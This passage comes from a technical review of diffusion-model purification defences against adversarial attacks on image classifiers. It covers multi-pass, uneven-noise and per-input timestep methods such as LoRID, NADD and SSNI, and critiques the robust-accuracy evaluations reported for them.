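| 0 (no purification) | 55.32% | 69.03% |
| 100 | 54.02% | 58.24% |
| 200 | 51.52% | 52.97% |

The more robust classifier loses more, 16 points by step 200. This is likely because it already withstands most perturbations of this size, so the purifier has little left to remove but still damages the picture. The classifier was also not trained on purified images.

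Nie and colleagues reported that purification made adversarially trained classifiers more robust, but their attacks used adjoint gradients. Lee and Kim found that purification made these classifiers less robust, and Wang and colleagues found the same. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a TRADES classifier had a robust accuracy of 53.1% alone and 49% to 51% with DiffPure, depending on the attack. Another classifier had 60.0% alone and 52% to 54% with DiffPure.

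One of their results shows why such a comparison needs more than one attack. With a purifier that repeatedly adjusts the image to make it more probable, the second classifier scored 69.37% against PGD, apparently nine points higher than without purification. Wang and colleagues' own attack reduced this to 56.48%, below the score without purification. A defender with a robust classifier should therefore include t* = 0 among the candidates and test it as carefully as the others.

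### A grid for reporting the timestep

These results suggest reporting a grid instead of one tuned score. The defender chooses several timesteps, including zero, and several budgets, including zero, and runs more than one attack in every cell. If R(t, ε, a) is the accuracy at timestep t and budget ε under attack a, each cell reports the worst case:

W(t, ε) = min over a of R(t, ε, a)

The column for ε = 0 is the standard accuracy and needs no attack. Let t(ε′) be the timestep that the defender chose for an assumed budget ε′. If the real budget turns out to be ε, the loss is

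L(ε′, ε) = max over t of W(t, ε) − W(t(ε′), ε)

The defender should report this loss for budgets above and below the assumed one. The ImageNet sweep in *DiffAttack* is enough for a small example with one attack and two budgets.

| Assumed budget | Chosen step | Real budget | Accuracy | Best in the sweep | Loss, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 4/255 | 12.46% | 28.13% | 15.7 |
| 4/255 | 150 | 0 | 67.79% | 71.88% | 4.1 |

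Choosing step 150 lowers accuracy by 4.1 points when inputs are not attacked and raises it by 15.7 points when they are. If all mistakes are equally bad, step 150 is the better choice once more than about 21% of inputs are attacked. A real grid would add attack budgets such as 2/255 and 8/255, where the size of these differences is still unknown.

The attacks in each cell should include PGD+EOT with exact gradients, or with the finest surrogate that fits in memory. Practice still varies in 2026. *NADD* follows Lee and Kim in using the surrogate. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences, but uses it with full gradients to allow a comparison with adversarial training. According to *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026), memory limits and randomness still make these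 defences hard to evaluate, despite recent advances in computing gradients. An attack on the classifier alone takes little compute and is a useful baseline, but it shouldn't be used to choose the timestep.

The attack's settings also need checking at every timestep. Lee and Kim found that giving the attacker more denoising steps helped the attack slightly at timestep 100 but could make it less successful at timestep 200. A defender who chooses those settings at one timestep and reuses them at others may conclude that a t* is better when the attack was just badly tuned for it.

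For a random defence, the worst case should be the lowest average score under any single attack. Counting an image as lost if any attack changed its label would give the attacker an extra try with each attack added, and even clean images are quite often misclassified at least once over repeated tries. It is better to report the number of tries as a separate part of the threat model.

Four timesteps, three non-zero budgets and three attacks make 36 runs. If each run took ten days, as Lee and Kim needed for a run with 30 network calls, the full grid would take about a year on one graphics card. A defender can save time by testing every cell on a few images first and dropping timesteps that do badly at every budget. The same results also help check the attacks. Any perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so if accuracy in a row rises with the budget by more than the sampling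 error, the attack has failed and the defender should fix it before choosing a timestep.

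## Adding more noise without losing the image

A single timestep t* gives every pixel the same noise level at once, so a defender who hides more of the attack also loses more of the image. To reduce this tradeoff, several purifiers spread the noise over many short passes, concentrate it in part of the image, or add far more of it and steer the denoising back towards the input. Each approach replaces t* with at least two other settings, which also need tuning against an attack.

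### Several short passes

GDMP purifies an image in four passes of 36 steps each. Each pass adds noise to the previous pass's output and then removes it, so the image never carries more noise than 36 steps can add. On the linear schedule, that noise has a σ of 0.06 for pixels from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for DiffPure at step 100.

GDMP's four passes total 144 steps but add less noise than DiffPure. Each pass restarts at the beginning of the schedule, where the steps add very little noise, so the four passes add about as much noise variance as one pass to step 75. The table repeats this calculation for two later multi-pass purifiers, Lee and Kim's gradual schedule and Zollicoffer and colleagues' LoRID. The last column sums the variances of the passes, so it measures the total noise added, which is more than the image contains at any one time.

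| Defence | Passes × steps | Total steps | σ in the largest pass | Combined σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 1 × 100 | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | 4 × 36 | 144 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Gradual schedule, CIFAR-10 | 4 × 30, 2 × 50, 2 × 125 | 470 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| LoRID, CIFAR-10 | 24 × 20 | 480 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | 1 × 150 | 150 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Gradual schedule, ImageNet | 4 × 30, 2 × 50, 2 × 200 | 620 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
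| LoRID, ImageNet | 30 × 5 | 150 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Splitting the noise over four rounds didn't help GDMP. On CIFAR-10, GDMP without guidance towards the input had 87.70% standard accuracy and 38.44% robust accuracy against PGD+EOT with surrogate gradients, while DiffPure had 90.07% and 46.84%. GDMP adds less noise in total, which may explain its lower robust accuracy but makes its lower standard accuracy more surprising. The four rounds of denoising seem to damage the image even though each has little noise to remove.

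Lee and Kim also varied the number of passes, keeping each at step 100. More passes raised robust accuracy and steadily lowered standard accuracy. On ImageNet, with passes of 200 steps and a much shortened denoiser, a second pass raised robust accuracy from 19.84% to 25.00% and lowered standard accuracy from 64.80% to 59.06%. An extra pass therefore involves much the same tradeoff as a larger t*.

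The gradual schedule uses fewer steps in the early passes than in the later ones, because this improved robustness in trials. On CIFAR-10 it runs four passes of 30 steps, two of 50 and two of 125. The last two passes take 200 steps each on ImageNet and 80 each on SVHN. The defence repeats the whole sequence ten times and combines the ten predictions.

| Test, under PGD+EOT | Standard, DiffPure | Standard, gradual | Robust, DiffPure | Robust, gradual |
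|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255, WideResNet-28-10 | 90.07% | 90.16% | 46.84% | 55.82% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255, WideResNet-70-16 | 90.43% | 90.53% | 51.13% | 56.88% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5, WideResNet-28-10 | 91.41% | 90.16% | 79.45% | 83.59% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255, ResNet-50 | 71.48% | 70.74% | 38.71% | 42.15% |

Robust accuracy rises in every row, while standard accuracy falls slightly or not at all. (The text of the paper puts the ImageNet gain at 4.34 points, but the tabulated scores differ by 3.44.) These gains can't all be attributed to the schedule, though, because its last passes use more noise than DiffPure does, and it gets ten votes where DiffPure normally gets one. Voting alone can raise standard accuracy substantially. With single passes at step 200 on CIFAR-10, combining 40 runs raised it by 8.17 points and left robust accuracy about the same. Most likely, the heavier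 noise and extra passes improve robustness, and the votes restore the standard accuracy that would otherwise be lost. The method needs 4,700 network calls for each CIFAR-10 image, compared with about 100 for DiffPure.

The attack on the gradual schedule was also coarser. No attacker could fit all 470 denoising steps in memory, so Lee and Kim tried six shortened versions, or surrogates, and reported the most damaging. That surrogate made one pass at each of the three noise levels and seven network calls in all, while the attack on DiffPure made 20. A coarser surrogate had made DiffPure look up to 16 points more robust, so some of the nine-point gain on CIFAR-10 could come from the coarser attack. Surrogates with 12 and 20 calls did no better against the gradual schedule, though, leaving robust accuracy at 56.13% and 56.80%. Zollicoffer and colleagues object that the attackers in these tests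 were unaware of the defence. This slightly overstates the problem, since the best surrogate used all three noise levels, but none of the six covered all eight passes.

LoRID takes the idea much further, typically with 10 to 40 passes at very small timesteps. Zollicoffer and colleagues support this with a bound on how far the result lies from the clean image. For L passes of t/L steps each, the expected error is at most

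L · [MMSE(t/L) + δ_DDPM(t/L)] + ‖ε_a‖

where MMSE and δ_DDPM are the unavoidable error and the network's extra error, as in their single-pass bounds, and ‖ε_a‖ is the length of the perturbation. For Gaussian data, the MMSE part is 0.97 for one pass of 600 steps and 0.41 for ten passes of 60. They conclude that a defender with a fixed number of denoising steps should spend them on many short passes.

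The trouble with this comparison is that it holds the number of steps fixed and lets the noise vary. Ten passes of 60 steps add only about 1% of the noise variance of one pass of 600. Suppose instead that the total variance v is fixed and divided equally among the passes. In the same Gaussian example, the MMSE part becomes

L · (v/L) / (1 + v/L) = v / (1 + v/L)

which grows with L. A single pass to step 184 adds as much noise as the ten passes of 60, and its value is 0.30, lower than their 0.41. So the theorem favours short passes because they add less noise. The perturbation also appears at full length in the bound whatever L is, which means that the bound says nothing about how well either scheme removes it.

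Liu and Wei's compression rates are a better argument for short passes. A small change to the image keeps 55% of its size after one pass of 10 steps and 23% after one pass of 100. If every pass shrank the change by the same factor, three passes of 10 steps would leave 17%, with far less noise than one pass of 100. Later passes probably shrink it less, because what survives the first pass lies in directions that the denoiser tends to preserve.

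On CIFAR-10, LoRID with 24 passes of 20 steps had a standard accuracy of 84.20% and a robust accuracy of 59.14% under AutoAttack with exact gradients, though another table in the same paper gives the robust accuracy as 54.14%. The DiffPure figures listed for comparison are 89.02% and 46.88%. LoRID's standard accuracy is therefore 4.8 points lower than DiffPure's, while its robust accuracy is either 12.3 or 7.3 points higher. If all mistakes are equally bad, LoRID is the better choice only when more than 28% of inputs are attacked, or more than 40% if the lower robust accuracy is correct.

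The ImageNet result is harder to believe. Zollicoffer and colleagues report 73.98% standard and 56.54% robust accuracy from 30 passes of five steps. Each pass adds noise with a σ of about 0.01, less than the 0.016 by which the attacker may change a pixel, and all 30 together add less noise than one pass to step 50. In the *DiffAttack* sweep, a single pass to step 50 had only 12.46% robust accuracy. Repeated denoising may explain the difference, which would fit the compression argument. But the attack used surrogate gradients through a very long chain of passes, and the paper labels the same score AutoAttack in one table and PGD+EOT in another. It would be best to test this setting against an attack with exact gradients before anyone copies it.

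Before the first pass, LoRID can also compress the image with Tucker decomposition, which keeps the strongest patterns and discards weak ones. This helps only against large perturbations. Against attacks on the classifier alone, it raised robust accuracy from 69.87% to 78.04% at a budget of 32/255, even with fewer passes, but made no real difference at 8/255.

The defender now has to choose both the number of steps per pass and the number of passes, and these settings still trade standard accuracy against robustness. Zollicoffer and colleagues choose them mainly by checking that standard accuracy stays acceptable, and they acknowledge that the settings with the best standard accuracy are less robust. With a WideResNet-70-16, 20 passes of 25 steps gave 84.6% standard and 66.4% robust accuracy, while 40 passes of 10 steps gave 86.9% and 59.2%.

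### Uneven noise

The amount of noise can also vary across the image within a single pass. In *Divide and Conquer*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) add strong noise where the classifier's attention is highest and weak noise elsewhere. They reason that a perturbation does most harm in the regions the classifier relies on, and that the rest of the image, with less noise, can preserve the scene.

Their method builds a mask from the attacked image in one run of the classifier. After each main block of the network, it combines the strengths of all the channels into one map, enlarges the map to the size of the image and normalises it. The mask M contains every pixel that exceeds a threshold τ in at least one block's map. The noised image is then

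x(t_l, t_s) = M ⊙ x(t_l) + (1 − M) ⊙ x(t_s)

where t_l is the larger timestep, t_s the smaller one, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel.

A standard diffusion model is trained on images with the same amount of noise everywhere, so the denoising has two stages. Between t_l and t_s, the model denoises only the masked region. At each step, the method replaces everything outside the mask with the input plus fresh noise at the level for that step. This is inpainting, which fills in a missing part of a picture from its surroundings. Below t_s, the noise is even, and the model denoises the whole image normally.

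Inpainting can produce a patch that matches its surroundings in texture but not in content. An existing remedy adds noise back and repeats each step about 20 times. Pei and colleagues replace the repeats with one larger jump, which adds several steps' worth of noise and removes it in a single network call. In a ten-step test on one CIFAR-10 image, this cut the running time from 64 seconds to 7 and memory use from 27.4 GB to 3.4 GB. The memory saving also helps evaluation, because an attacker can backpropagate through more of the defence.

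The method replaces t* with three settings, t_l, t_s and τ. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was highest with t_l = 0.2 and t_s = 0.05, on either side of DiffPure's 0.1. On ImageNet the values are 0.4 and 0.2. The threshold τ is about 0.8, and raising it shrinks the mask, which improves standard accuracy but removes less of the attack. τ could cause trouble in a reimplementation, because the paper normalises each map with a softmax over all pixels. The values then add up to 1, so at most one pixel per map could exceed 0.8. The code presumably rescales the map first.

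With a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, standard accuracy was 93.16%, and robust accuracy was 59.38% under PGD+EOT with surrogate gradients and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The gradual schedule scored 55.82% under the same type of attack. The paper's comparison table lists DiffPure at 56.84%, but Lee and Kim measured 46.84%, so the improvement over DiffPure is larger than the table suggests.

The results on ImageNet and SVHN are more informative, because Pei and colleagues also tested DiffPure at three timesteps.

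| Defence | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, robust | SVHN, standard | SVHN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, t* = 0.2 | 73.96% | 40.63% | 92.57% | 35.54% |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.3 | 72.85% | 48.24% | 85.74% | 45.12% |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.4 | 61.71% | 41.67% | 73.63% | 43.55% |
| Divide and Conquer | 74.51% | 60.06% | 90.04% | 62.50% |

Uneven noise beats the best even noise by 12 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet and 17 on SVHN, with higher standard accuracy in both cases. The published algorithm combines several runs, which may account for part of that lead. The ImageNet budget is also unclear, since the caption gives 8/255 but the adversarially trained classifiers in the same table have the scores that Lee and Kim list for 4/255. The best DiffPure timestep here is 0.3, twice the best value in the *DiffAttack* sweep on the same type of classifier. Even for a plain purifier, the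 best t* evidently depends a good deal on the details of the attack and code.

A bigger concern is that an attacker might be able to change the mask, since the defence computes it from the attacked image using the classifier the attacker wants to fool. An ordinary gradient attack will tend to put perturbations outside the mask, where they survive better, so the reported scores should already reflect that weakness. But the attack will treat the mask itself as fixed, because the gradient of a hard threshold is zero almost everywhere. To get round this, an attacker could replace the threshold with a smooth step when computing gradients, as in BPDA. Pei and colleagues report no such attack.

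If an attacker could empty the mask, the defence would become ordinary purification at 0.2, which has a robust accuracy of about 41% in the paper's ImageNet table. If the attacker could make the mask cover the whole image, the defence would become purification at 0.4, with about 42%. Either way, the gain from uneven noise would disappear. Moving the mask that far within a small budget may be impossible, especially as the attacker must also change the label, but we can't know without testing it.

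Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MANI-Pure*, place the noise according to frequency. They observe that common attacks put most of their energy into high frequencies, meaning fine detail, where natural images are weak. Their method takes the Fourier transform of the attacked image, divides the frequencies into n bands, and computes the average magnitude M_i in each. A band then gets the weight

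w_i = 1 / (M_i^γ + ε₀)

where ε₀ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Weak bands get large weights, and a larger γ exaggerates the difference. An inverse Fourier transform turns the weights into a map W with one value per pixel, and the method multiplies the Gaussian noise by W before adding it to the image. Huang and colleagues settle on eight bands and a γ of 1.6 to 1.8, and they keep an ordinary timestep of 100, so this method adds settings without removing any.

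As written, the formula may not concentrate the noise in the high frequencies as intended. Multiplying independent noise by a fixed map makes it stronger at some pixels than at others, but its expected power is still the same at every frequency. The method would need to multiply by the weights before the inverse transform.

The denoising half of MANI-Pure comes from an earlier method, FreqPure, and accounts for most of the improvement. At every denoising step, FreqPure restores the input's low-frequency magnitudes and keeps the low-frequency phases close to the original ones. On CIFAR-10, with CLIP as the classifier, robust accuracy was 85.55% for the baseline, 86.33% with uneven noise alone, 90.17% with FreqPure alone and 91.02% with both. The uneven noise adds less than one point with or without FreqPure, or about four images out of 512.

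These scores are not comparable with those of Lee and Kim. The attack ran for ten steps instead of 200, and DiffPure's robust accuracy was within a point of its standard accuracy. The attack therefore hardly worked on DiffPure, so the test can't show which purifier is more robust.

The frequency weights look open to manipulation too. With γ at 1.8, an attacker who doubles the average magnitude in a band cuts that band's weight to 29% of its original value, and the weakest bands are the easiest to double. The weights are easier to test than the mask because they change smoothly with the image, so an attack with full gradients can exploit them. FreqPure may be more vulnerable, because it restores the low frequencies of the attacked input, and the smooth perturbations that Kassis and colleagues used to defeat DiffPure lie in that range.

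### Heavy noise with a pull back to the input

GDMP steers the denoising towards the input, which should allow much more noise because the input still shows what the picture was. At each denoising step, it compares the image with an equally noised copy of the input and nudges it towards that copy. But the input also contains the attack, and in Lee and Kim's tests the guidance undid much of the purification, cutting robust accuracy from 38.44% to 24.06% or 6.88%, depending on the similarity measure.

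*NADD* attributes this failure to pulling the image too close to the input, and aims at a ring around it instead. For each image, the method picks a random direction and a random distance between κ_min and κ_max, and takes the point that lies there as its target. Writing u for this random offset from the input x, each denoising step becomes a weighted average:

next image = (1 − w) · (ordinary denoising step) + w · (x + u)

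The weight w shrinks slowly as the noise level falls, following the ratio of the current level to the highest level, raised to the power β. w is zero below the stopping level. The defender therefore has to set the initial noise, the stopping level, both radii, β, and the amount of fresh noise added during denoising.

The published values suggest that the ring matters less than the name implies. The radii for CIFAR-10 are 0.75 and 1.0, while an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 norm of 3.5 if the pixels run from −1 to 1. The offset is random, and a random direction among 3,072 pixel values is nearly perpendicular to the perturbation, so the target still contains almost all of the attack. With β at 0.01 to 0.03, w stays above about 0.85 until the correction stops. By then the image is mostly the attacked input plus a small offset, and little of the heavy initial noise remains.

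So the purifying must happen mainly after the correction stops, which fits the near-zero robust accuracy of *NADD* when the correction never stops. Stopping early seems to be the main difference between the method and GDMP's guidance. It is less clear why an initial σ of 16 gives better robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than a lower one. *NADD* conjectures that more noise helps to deceive attacks that rely on the diffusion model's estimates. If so, the extra noise protects by making the attack harder to compute, and a better attack could remove the benefit. The ImageNet setting uses an initial σ of only 2.

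A theorem in the paper guarantees that, if w is large enough, the image will with high probability be within κ_max of the input when the correction stops. For 38 steps, an initial σ of 16, a κ_max of 1 and a failure probability of 10%, w would have to be at least 0.99 throughout, but in the CIFAR-10 settings it falls below that near the stopping level. The theorem also only bounds the distance to the input, which may itself be attacked, and doesn't guarantee a correct label.

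On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, *NADD* reports a standard accuracy of 90.22% and an ℓ∞ robust accuracy of 59.52% under PGD+EOT, compared with 55.82% for the gradual schedule. NADD's denoising run is short enough for an attacker to backpropagate through all of it, whereas the attack on the gradual schedule used a surrogate, so NADD should, if anything, have faced the stronger attack. AutoAttack was weaker than PGD+EOT against NADD for ℓ∞ attacks, leaving robust accuracy at 71.09%, but stronger for ℓ2 attacks, leaving it at 81.03% compared with 85.30% under PGD+EOT.

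On ImageNet, *NADD* reports 76.23% standard accuracy and 44.23% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The paper calls this a record and compares it with 42.15% for the gradual schedule and 38.71% for DiffPure, but both of those scores come from PGD+EOT. On CIFAR-10, PGD+EOT lowered NADD's own ℓ∞ score by nearly 12 points more than AutoAttack did, so a two-point lead across different attacks is no evidence of a better defence.

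The speed gain is much clearer. NADD needs 29 steps and 1.08 seconds to purify an ImageNet image on an H100 graphics card, compared with 4.13 seconds for DiffPure and 46.98 for the gradual schedule. The last figure appears to cover only one of the schedule's ten runs, so the actual difference is probably larger than the 43-fold difference in the table. A faster purifier is also easier to attack properly, which makes its scores more trustworthy.

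ScoreOpt, which repeatedly adjusts the image instead of denoising it from one t*, ran into the same difficulty when it used a plain pull towards the input. At each randomly drawn noise level σ, the version that Zhang and colleagues prefer changes the current image x to reduce

‖D(x + σε₁) − x‖² + ‖D(x + σε₁) − D(x_a + σε₂)‖²

where D is a one-step denoiser, x_a is the attacked input, and ε₁ and ε₂ are separate draws of noise. The first term moves x towards images that denoising leaves unchanged, which are the ones the diffusion model finds probable. The second keeps x from drifting to a different picture.

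The second term compares the two images only after both have been noised and denoised, which has already removed part of the perturbation from x_a. NADD's early stop serves a similar purpose, since both methods are meant to use the input to preserve the picture without copying its finest details. ScoreOpt also has a faster variant that adjusts the noised image and denoises it once at the end. In either variant, the defender must choose the noise range and the number and size of the adjustments.

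## Setting a separate timestep for each input

The defences described so far add as much noise to an unattacked image as to an attacked one. A defence with a per-input timestep measures something about each image and adds less noise to those that look clean. The main method of this kind for image classifiers, SSNI, raised DiffPure's standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.6 points and left its robust accuracy about the same. But SSNI starts from a shared timestep t* tuned to an assumed attack, and the other per-input rules make similar assumptions.

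### Why inputs may need different amounts of noise

Purifying an unattacked image mostly harms it, because there is no perturbation to hide. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure at step 100 lowers standard accuracy by about five points. A defender who could recognise every clean image and leave it alone would recover those points without losing robust accuracy.

Removing a smaller perturbation probably takes less noise, but a timestep shared by all inputs has to be large enough for the strongest attack the defender expects.

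The defender sees only the input, not the perturbation, so a per-input rule needs a signal that the defender can compute from the input and that rises with the size of the perturbation. It also needs a function that turns the signal into a timestep.

Even a perfect estimate of the perturbation's size would not be enough to choose the timestep, because images also differ in how much noise can be added before their class is lost. The dog that became a "frog" after purification at step 100 may be an example. None of the rules below directly measures how much noise an image can tolerate.

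### The score norm as a signal

SSNI (sample-specific score-aware noise injection) uses the score norm, or length of the score, as its signal. This norm tends to be greater for improbable images. The score is the network's noise prediction, negated and divided by √(1 − α). An adversarial perturbation somewhat resembles noise, so an attack should increase the predicted noise and therefore the score norm.

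Earlier work had used the score norm to tell attacked images from clean ones. Sun and colleagues attacked one batch of clean CIFAR-10 images with PGD+EOT at ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 8/255 and found that the norm rose with the budget.

This is encouraging but weak evidence for a rule that has to work on single images. The test compares the same images at different budgets, whereas a defender sees each image once and doesn't know the budget. The rule's usefulness therefore depends on whether an attack increases the score's norm by more than the norm already varies between clean images. A clean photograph of gravel has far more fine detail than one of the sky, so its score may well have a larger norm than that of an attacked photograph of the sky, even if the norm rises with the budget.

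There is also a practical difficulty. The network takes a timestep as input, which tells it how much noise to expect, and for an attacked image no value is correct. Scores computed at different timesteps have different lengths, so the choice would bias the result. Sun and colleagues get round this by averaging the score over a range of small timesteps:

EPS(x) = E_{t ~ U(0, 20)} [∇ log p_t(x)]

The expected perturbation score of an input x, EPS(x), is the average of the score ∇ log p_t(x) over steps t drawn uniformly from 0 to 20, where p_t is the density of images noised to step t. SSNI uses the length of this average, ‖EPS(x)‖. On the linear schedule, the noise on a typical pixel passes 8/255, the largest ℓ∞ change in the CIFAR-10 tests, at about step 15, so the range ends slightly above that noise level.

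### From the norm to a timestep

A norm means nothing by itself, so SSNI compares it with the norms of 5,000 clean images taken from the training data. (If the score network trained on these images too, they may look slightly cleaner to it than new photographs do.) Sun and colleagues tried two functions. The linear one is

t(x) = (‖EPS(x)‖ − ξ_min) / (ξ_max − ξ_min) · t* + b

where t(x) is the timestep for input x, and t* is the shared timestep that DiffPure would use. ξ_min and ξ_max are the smallest and largest norms among the 5,000 reference images and the input itself, which keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. The constant b adds the same number of steps to every input.

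With b = 0, an input with a smaller norm than every reference image gets no noise, and an input with a larger norm than all of them gets t*. The weakness is that the scale depends entirely on the reference images with the smallest and largest norms. One unusually detailed photograph among the 5,000 raises ξ_max, which lowers the timestep of nearly every other input, including attacked ones.

The other function is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends:

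t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(‖EPS(x)‖ − μ)/τ))

Here μ is the average norm of the 5,000 reference images, and the temperature τ controls how gradually the curve rises. Sun and colleagues set τ to 20. The table shows the formula worked out for t* = 100 and b = 0, with σ from the linear schedule.

| Norm of the input | Step of 1,000 | σ, pixels from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| μ − 40 | 12 | 0.03 |
| μ − 20 | 27 | 0.05 |
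| μ | 50 | 0.09 |
| μ + 20 | 73 | 0.12 |
| μ + 40 | 88 | 0.15 |
| μ + 60 | 95 | 0.16 |

With b = 0, SSNI never adds more noise than DiffPure. An input whose score norm equals the clean average gets step 50, half of DiffPure's 100, and no input gets more than 100. If an attacker used twice the assumed ℓ∞ budget, keeping the noise in proportion to the perturbation would take about step 190, which SSNI can't reach however large the score norm becomes. A positive b raises the limit, but it also gives the average clean image b/2 more steps.

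A τ of 20 may not suit other attacks or datasets. Sun and colleagues chose it because robust accuracy peaked there in a sweep on CIFAR-10 under PGD+EOT at 8/255, so it is tuned to an attack just as t* is. Whether 20 is large or small also depends on how widely score norms vary between images. These norms tend to grow with the number of pixel values, so on ImageNet the same τ would make the curve closer to a step function.

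Sun and colleagues also argue briefly that per-input timesteps are more flexible, because a shared timestep t* is a special case of a per-input rule, with a function that ignores the norm and always returns t*. The best possible per-input rule is therefore at least as good as the best shared timestep, but the linear function and the sigmoid may not be. Sun and colleagues list the choice of function among the method's limitations, and Huang and colleagues call SSNI and similar strategies "largely fixed or heuristic".

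### What SSNI gained

Sun and colleagues added SSNI to DiffPure, to GDMP without guidance, and to Lee and Kim's gradual schedule. The table gives their results for the sigmoid under PGD+EOT with surrogate gradients. The classifier was a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The errors are standard deviations over three runs on the same 512 images.

| Purifier and budget | Standard, shared t* | Standard, SSNI | Robust, shared t* | Robust, SSNI |
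|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 89.71 ± 0.72% | 93.29 ± 0.37% | 47.98 ± 0.64% | 48.63 ± 0.56% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 92.45 ± 0.64% | 94.08 ± 0.33% | 36.72 ± 1.05% | 40.95 ± 0.65% |
| Gradual schedule, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 90.10 ± 0.18% | 93.55 ± 0.55% | 56.05 ± 1.11% | 56.45 ± 0.28% |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.80 ± 0.84% | 93.95 ± 0.70% | 82.81 ± 0.97% | 82.75 ± 1.01% |
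| DiffPure, ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 68.23 ± 0.92% | 70.25 ± 0.56% | 30.34 ± 0.72% | 33.66 ± 1.04% |
| GDMP, ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 74.22 ± 0.12% | 75.07 ± 0.18% | 0.39 ± 0.03% | 5.21 ± 0.24% |
| Gradual schedule, ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 70.18 ± 0.60% | 72.69 ± 0.80% | 42.45 ± 0.92% | 43.48 ± 0.25% |

On CIFAR-10, the gain is mostly in standard accuracy. For DiffPure under the ℓ∞ attack, standard accuracy rises by 3.58 points (about 18 of 512 images), which recovers roughly 70% of the accuracy lost to purification on clean images. Robust accuracy rises by 0.65 points (about three images), which is about the size of the variation between runs. GDMP is the exception, with a robust gain of more than four points, though it started from a much lower score.

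SSNI's higher standard accuracy is about what one would expect from using less noise. DiffPure's standard accuracy fell by two points between steps 75 and 100, and extending that slope backwards gives about 93% at step 50, where the sigmoid puts an average clean image. A defender could get that accuracy by lowering the shared timestep, but SSNI seems to achieve it without also lowering robust accuracy. If the attack was as effective against SSNI as against DiffPure, attacked images must have received enough extra noise to make up for the lower starting point.

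The ImageNet results give some support to this reading. DiffPure's robust accuracy rose by 3.3 points, or about 17 images. Less noise alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because robust accuracy in the *DiffAttack* sweep was lower at steps 50 and 100 than at step 150. GDMP gained more on ImageNet, but it fails on 95% of attacked images, which is too many for it to be a useful defence.

The choice of function matters. With the linear function, DiffPure on CIFAR-10 had a standard accuracy of 92.97 ± 0.42% and an ℓ∞ robust accuracy of 46.35 ± 0.72%, below the 47.98% for the shared timestep. With the gradual schedule, robust accuracy fell further, from 56.05% to 53.71%. The problem with ξ_max would produce such losses, since attacked images whose norms lie within the clean range get a timestep below t*, but Sun and colleagues don't test that explanation. For DiffPure, the linear function gains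 3.3 points on clean images and loses 1.6 on attacked ones, so if all mistakes are equally bad, it beats the shared timestep unless more than about two thirds of inputs are attacked.

Which accuracy improved more depended on the classifier. With a Swin Transformer on CIFAR-10, SSNI raised DiffPure's standard accuracy by only 0.2 points, from 88.48% to 88.67%, and its robust accuracy by 2.5 points, from 37.11% to 39.65%. SSNI doesn't use the classifier to compute its timesteps, so the two classifiers must differ in how they respond to the same change in noise. A defender can't assume that the pattern in the table will hold for another classifier.

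Against AutoAttack and two attacks that use diffusion models, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Under BPDA+EOT, DiffPure's robust accuracy rose by 0.2 points and the gradual schedule's fell by 1.1. None of these changes is large, but together they make it less likely that there is a serious loss of robustness on CIFAR-10 that the PGD+EOT results don't show.

Averaging the score also helped. When Sun and colleagues used a single score norm with the sigmoid, DiffPure still reached 92.84 ± 0.18% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, but robust accuracy fell to 47.20 ± 1.22%, a drop too small relative to the error to say much about. The evidence from GDMP is stronger, as robust accuracy rose from 34.24 ± 1.45% with the single score to 40.95 ± 0.65% with the average. With the linear function, averaging made no clear difference to DiffPure's robust accuracy (46.92% with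 the single score, 46.35% with the average).

SSNI also required a change to DiffPure, because the solver for the original differential equation can't take a different timestep for each image in a batch. Sun and colleagues replaced the solver with the stepwise denoiser, which they also used for the shared timestep. With a shared timestep of 100, the solver and the stepwise denoiser had almost the same accuracies, so this change doesn't explain the gains.

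### The added time

Computing the average score takes extra network calls before purification begins. On an A100 graphics card, the sigmoid version of SSNI raised DiffPure's time per image from 3.9 to 4.5 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 9.0 to 14.4 seconds on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues call the method lightweight, which seems fair for the 14% increase on CIFAR-10 but less so for the 61% increase on ImageNet.

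The increase is nearly the same for all three purifiers, about 0.6 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 seconds on ImageNet, so it is proportionally smallest for the slow ones. The gradual schedule on ImageNet went from 35.1 to 40.6 seconds. Smaller timesteps should shorten the denoising of clean images, but any time saved was less than the time spent computing the score.

### The proof in the appendix

An appendix to the SSNI paper tries to connect score norms to timesteps mathematically. Its main proposition states that the score norms of one image at two timesteps t₁ and t₂ differ by more than any chosen amount, provided that t₁ and t₂ are far enough apart. The proof first limits how fast the squared norm can change:

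| ‖s(x, t₂)‖² − ‖s(x, t₁)‖² | ≤ C · K · ‖s(x, ξ)‖ · |t₂ − t₁|

Here s is the score, C and K are constants, and ξ is some time between t₁ and t₂. This is an upper bound on how much the norm changes, but the next step requires a lower bound. The proof substitutes the right-hand side into an inequality that points the other way, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

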